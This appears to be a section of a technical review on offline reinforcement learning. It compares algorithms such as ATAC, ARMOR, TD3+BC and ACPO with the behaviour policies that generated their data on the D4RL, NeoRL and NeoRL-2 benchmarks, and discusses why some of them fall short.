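For safe policy improvement, it is more useful to compare each trained policy with the policy that generated its training data than to rank algorithms against each other, as published benchmark tables mostly do.

### ATAC on D4RL

The most widely used benchmark is *D4RL* (2020), which was designed around features of practical data such as partial observability and human demonstrations. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on 24 of its logs. Half come from three simulated running robots (hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah). The others come from a simulated robotic hand that turns a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or relocates a ball. D4RL reports a normalised score,

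100 × (J(π) − J(random)) / (J(expert) − J(random)),

so a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. Scores above 100 are possible.

Cheng and colleagues tried ten values of β, the weight of the Bellman error, between 0 and 256, and trained ten networks from different random seeds for each. They ran the trained policies in the simulator and reported the median score for the best value of β. A user with only a log could not choose β this way. All ten seeds also share the same log, so the spread in their scores reflects randomness in training, not the randomness in the log that δ covers in the safe policy improvement criterion.

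The table shows nine of the 24 logs. The last column is for a version of ATAC with absolute pessimism.

| Log | Behaviour policy | ATAC | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| hammer-expert | 96.3 | 126.9 | 99.2 |
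| door-expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| hammer-human | 25.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| pen-human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| relocate-human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

ATAC beat the behaviour policy on all 12 running logs and on two of the four logs from expert hand policies, and fell slightly short on the other two. It lost on all eight logs that contain human demonstrations or a mixture of demonstrations and imitations of them. No other algorithm in the comparison matched the behaviour policy on any of those eight. The version with absolute pessimism beat the behaviour policy on 10 of the 24 logs, compared with 14 for ATAC.

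Some of the gains are easier to achieve than they look. A medium-replay log contains everything a learning agent did before it reached medium skill, so early failures lower the log's average return. An algorithm can beat that average by imitating the later episodes.

### Why human demonstrations were harder

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' policy was outside ATAC's policy class. A person's next movement can depend on earlier ones, whereas ATAC's policy is a Gaussian distribution over actions that depends only on the current state.

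Memory is probably not the whole explanation. Hopper-medium-expert mixes runs from two policies, so its actions also depend on which policy is acting, which the state doesn't show. ATAC still beat that log's average by 47 points. In theory, too, memory makes no difference to the achievable return when the state is fully observed, because a memoryless policy with the same discounted frequency of each state-action pair as the demonstrator has the same expected return.

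A Gaussian may be unable to represent that memoryless policy. If demonstrators turn the pen clockwise half the time and anticlockwise half the time, the mean of a Gaussian fitted to their actions is not to turn it. The tests used the mean as the action, which would make this problem worse.

Inaccurate critics cannot fully explain the losses, because ATAC also failed on the human logs at β = 0, where it imitates the logged actions without using rewards.

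### The sweep over β

ATAC's theorem guarantees improvement over a range of β, so Cheng and colleagues plotted the results for each value. On the hopper logs, ATAC outperformed the behaviour policy at almost every β except very large ones, which agrees with the theory. In one case, it did so for β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range.

These plots use the best of nine checkpoints saved during training, and tests in the simulator are again needed to find it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the relative gain or loss of every policy from the 100th training epoch onwards, across all seeds and values of β. The median policy beat the behaviour policy on 11 of the 24 logs, and there were only six logs on which at least 90% of the policies beat it.

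On hopper-medium-replay, the median policy earned more than six times the behaviour policy's return, but at least 30% of the policies had returns about 90% or more below the behaviour policy's. On hammer-expert, half of the policies had returns at least 60% below it. These figures include half-trained policies and values of β that a careful user would avoid, so they exaggerate the risk of starting at β = 0 and raising it slowly, as advised. But they show that the neural-network version can perform far worse than the behaviour policy within the tested range of β.

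### ARMOR with a baseline outside the data

ARMOR does not require the baseline to have produced the log. To test it, Bhardwaj and colleagues paired 14 D4RL logs of medium or human quality with baselines trained to imitate expert data, so the baselines often took actions that the logs did not contain.

The learned policy adds a correction to the baseline's action. For a range of β, ARMOR was no worse than the baseline on any of the 14 logs, judging by confidence intervals. Its interval lay entirely above the baseline's on five logs and overlapped it on the rest. The results were most striking for the hammer, door and relocate tasks, where ARMOR had made almost no progress when its baseline was learned by imitating the log.

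Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of safety, because a noisy experiment with few seeds produces wide intervals. Writing the policy as a correction to the baseline also helps, since a correction of zero reproduces the baseline exactly. The starting point makes no difference in theory, but when Bhardwaj and colleagues instead started from a network trained to copy the baseline's actions in the logged states, ARMOR matched the baseline on hopper, walker2d and hammer and could do far worse on other tasks.

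The correction did not always help. In a separate test with the usual baseline, a policy imitated from the log, ARMOR scored 118.8 on hammer-expert without the correction and 51.0 with it. The behaviour policy scored 96.3, so ARMOR improved on it only without the correction.

### Conservative logs in NeoRL

Many benchmark logs contain exploration that would be unacceptable in a working plant. In *NeoRL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) identified this as one of several gaps between benchmarks and practice, along with baselines that are too weak and a lack of validation before use. They collected logs from more cautious policies, in tasks that include industrial control, urban energy management and robot locomotion, and judged each new policy by whether it beat the one already in use.

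Random exploration lowers the return of the policy that collects the data, so a learner can exceed the logged return just by removing the noise. In the chiller example, if the 2% of steps with one chiller were deliberate exploration, the gain of 0.08 from always running two would not improve on the controller the engineer intended. An earlier version of the benchmark paper, *NeoRL* (2021), therefore compared algorithms with the behaviour policy run without noise. Some algorithms did worse than this policy, and some did worse than imitation of the log.

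### Delays and disturbances in NeoRL-2

Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) added seven tasks in *NeoRL-2*, with difficulties they met in industrial projects. The behaviour policies are deterministic and deliberately mediocre. Most logs hold about 100,000 steps, but three have 20,000 or fewer.

In the Pipeline task, water flows at a fixed speed through a 100-metre pipe, and the controller adjusts a gate at the inlet to keep the flow at the outlet close to a target. A change at the inlet reaches the outlet 25 steps later. The target is 50, 80, 110 or 140, and has a 0.3% chance of changing at each step. The controller observes the current flow and target, and the flows and gate settings of the last 25 steps, which makes 52 numbers in total. This history should be enough to work out what is already in the pipe. But the critic has to carry information back through 25 steps to learn a gate setting's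 effect, and with γ = 0.95, a reward that far ahead has only 28% of the weight of an immediate one.

RocketRecovery adds wind, an outside disturbance that the policy observes but cannot influence. The rocket's next position, speed and angle depend on their current values, the engine thrust and the wind. The log contains only 100 flights, in winds between −9.64 and 9.64, so it has few examples of any particular combination of wind, speed and height.

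Gao and colleagues compared nine algorithms, with three seeds each. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions. CQL, EDAC, MCQ and TD3+BC learn cautious critics or keep the policy close to the logged actions, while MOPO, COMBO, RAMBO and MOBILE also learn a model of the environment. Polixir, the company behind the benchmark, lists the difficulties in each task.

| Task | Main difficulty | Behaviour policy | Algorithms that beat it | Best score |
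|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Delay | 69.3 | CQL, EDAC, TD3+BC | 82.0 |
| Simglucose (insulin dosing) | Delay, outside factors | 73.9 | Cloning, TD3+BC | 75.1 |
| RocketRecovery | Wind, little data | 75.3 | MCQ, TD3+BC | 79.7 |
| RandomFrictionHopper | Varying friction | 28.7 | All except cloning | 35.1 |
| DMSD (two masses on springs) | Data from a rule-based controller | 56.6 | All nine | 78.7 |
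| Fusion (plasma control) | Very little data | 48.8 | All except MOPO and MOBILE | 59.6 |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | Speed limit, little data | 73.6 | None | 71.2 |

The algorithms beat the behaviour policy in 31 of the 63 combinations, and by more than two standard errors in 20 of them. Nineteen of those 20 were on RandomFrictionHopper, DMSD or Fusion, and the other was TD3+BC on RocketRecovery. TD3+BC had the best record, with six wins out of seven, although its gains on Simglucose and RandomFrictionHopper were less than one point. Some losses were very large. On Simglucose, seven of the nine algorithms scored below 35.

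Learning from rewards may explain little of some improvements over the log. Behaviour cloning, which doesn't use rewards, beat the log by 8 points on DMSD and by 6 on Fusion. The DMSD data come from a PID controller, which responds to accumulated past errors as well as the present one. Cloning cannot reproduce that memory from the six numbers it observes, but its memoryless policy still scored higher than the controller. TD3+BC and MOBILE also beat the DMSD log, but scored lower than cloning.

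### Results from 2026

All nine algorithms in Gao and colleagues' comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so newer methods may do better. In *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that their method scores best on four of the seven NeoRL-2 tasks and has the highest total, ahead of TD3+BC.

ACPO adjusts how strongly the log restricts the policy. It makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/α) times the behaviour policy's probability raised to the power λ/α, where α controls randomness and λ controls caution. Suppose the behaviour policy runs two chillers 98% of the time, the critic's Q-value is 2 points higher for running one chiller, and α = 1.

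| λ | Probability of one chiller |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.3% |

ACPO raises λ during training when the policy's actions are, on average, too unlikely under the behaviour policy, and lowers it when they are more likely than required. The user still has to choose how unlikely the actions may be on average. At a very large λ, ACPO takes the behaviour policy's most common action in every state, which can perform worse than the behaviour policy itself, whereas ATAC at β = 0 returns to the behaviour policy. This difference matters less on NeoRL-2, where the behaviour policies are deterministic.

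A method can have a higher total score than the behaviour policies and still do worse on individual tasks. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, TD3+BC totalled 449 against 426 for the behaviour policies, but it scored lower than the behaviour policy on SafetyHalfCheetah.

Researchers still use the original NeoRL. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) tests a new model-based method on NeoRL's three running robots, using low-, medium- and high-quality logs of 1,000 trajectories each. It compares the method with six other learning algorithms, including CQL, EDAC and MOBILE. D4RL is also still in use. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for policies that must withstand disturbances, takes most of its offline data from a public collection that includes D4RL's logs.

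As of 2026, algorithms can often beat the behaviour policy on D4RL's running tasks, and the best scores on NeoRL-2 have risen since 2025. But results on these benchmarks do not show that any algorithm reliably beats the behaviour policy across narrow logs, delays and disturbances.

### Separating the causes of failure

A score below the behaviour policy can have several causes, and most benchmarks change more than one thing between tasks.

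| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Available? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Same task, with and without the missing variable | Partly |
| Poor coverage | Same task and network, different logs | Yes, though other properties of the log also change |
| Values the critic cannot represent | Same log, different function classes | Not in these benchmarks |
| Unstable training | Same log and settings, different seeds and checkpoints | Yes |
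| Poor tuning | Results for every setting, not just the best | For β in ATAC and ARMOR |

Hidden state is a plausible cause of the failures on Simglucose. The policy observes a patient's current glucose level and 30 fixed attributes, but not recent meals or insulin doses, which continue to affect glucose for some time. Situations with different values can therefore look the same to the policy. In Pipeline, the observations include the recent past, and three algorithms outperform the log. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that hidden state made the difference. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) has a more suitable design, with separate conditions for partial observability, observation noise, action noise and delay. However, it is mainly meant to test algorithms that combine a log with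 an inaccurate simulator, which is a different problem from learning from a log alone.

Poor data coverage most likely explains the results on SafetyHalfCheetah. The robot receives more reward for running faster, but exceeding a speed of about 3.2 ends the run with a penalty of 100. The log contains 18 runs, none of which exceeds the limit. An algorithm that extrapolates from these runs is likely to predict a higher reward for going slightly faster. RAMBO's average score was −422. More runs from the same policy would not help, because that policy never exceeds the limit.

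D4RL allows a cleaner comparison because it has different logs for the same task. With the same robot and network architecture, ATAC scored 126.9 on hammer-expert and 1.5 on hammer-human. The network can therefore represent a good hammering policy, so the difference must come from the logs or their effect on training. The scores don't show whether the cause is poor coverage or demonstrations that a Gaussian policy cannot imitate.

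Training with several seeds can reveal instability. On RocketRecovery, RAMBO averaged −44 with a standard error of 263, so the same algorithm and log produced very different policies. The standard error is only a rough estimate because there were just three seeds.

Poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the losses on NeoRL-2, because Gao and colleagues picked each algorithm's best settings by testing policies in the simulator, having found no reliable way to evaluate them from the log. The same procedure makes the wins look larger. They tried nine settings for TD3+BC, and its average on Pipeline has a standard error of 7.5. If all nine settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of the nine averages would still be about 11 points too high, compared with a reported gain over the log of 12.7 points.

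A high score does not show that the critic is accurate. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes about 16,000 trained agents, many of them given deliberately wrong rewards, and reports that some of those still learned to behave well. When the logged behaviour is mostly sensible, staying close to it can be enough for a high score.

None of these benchmarks measures Bellman completeness, which would require the true backup of every function in the class. With a simulator, an experimenter could partially check it by restarting many times from the same logged state and action, averaging over the next states to get an accurate backup of a trained critic, and testing how closely a network of the same shape can fit that backup. If the fit remained poor with more data and longer training, that would be evidence that completeness fails for that critic. A good fit would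 not establish completeness, because the network might still be unable to represent the backups of other critics in the class.
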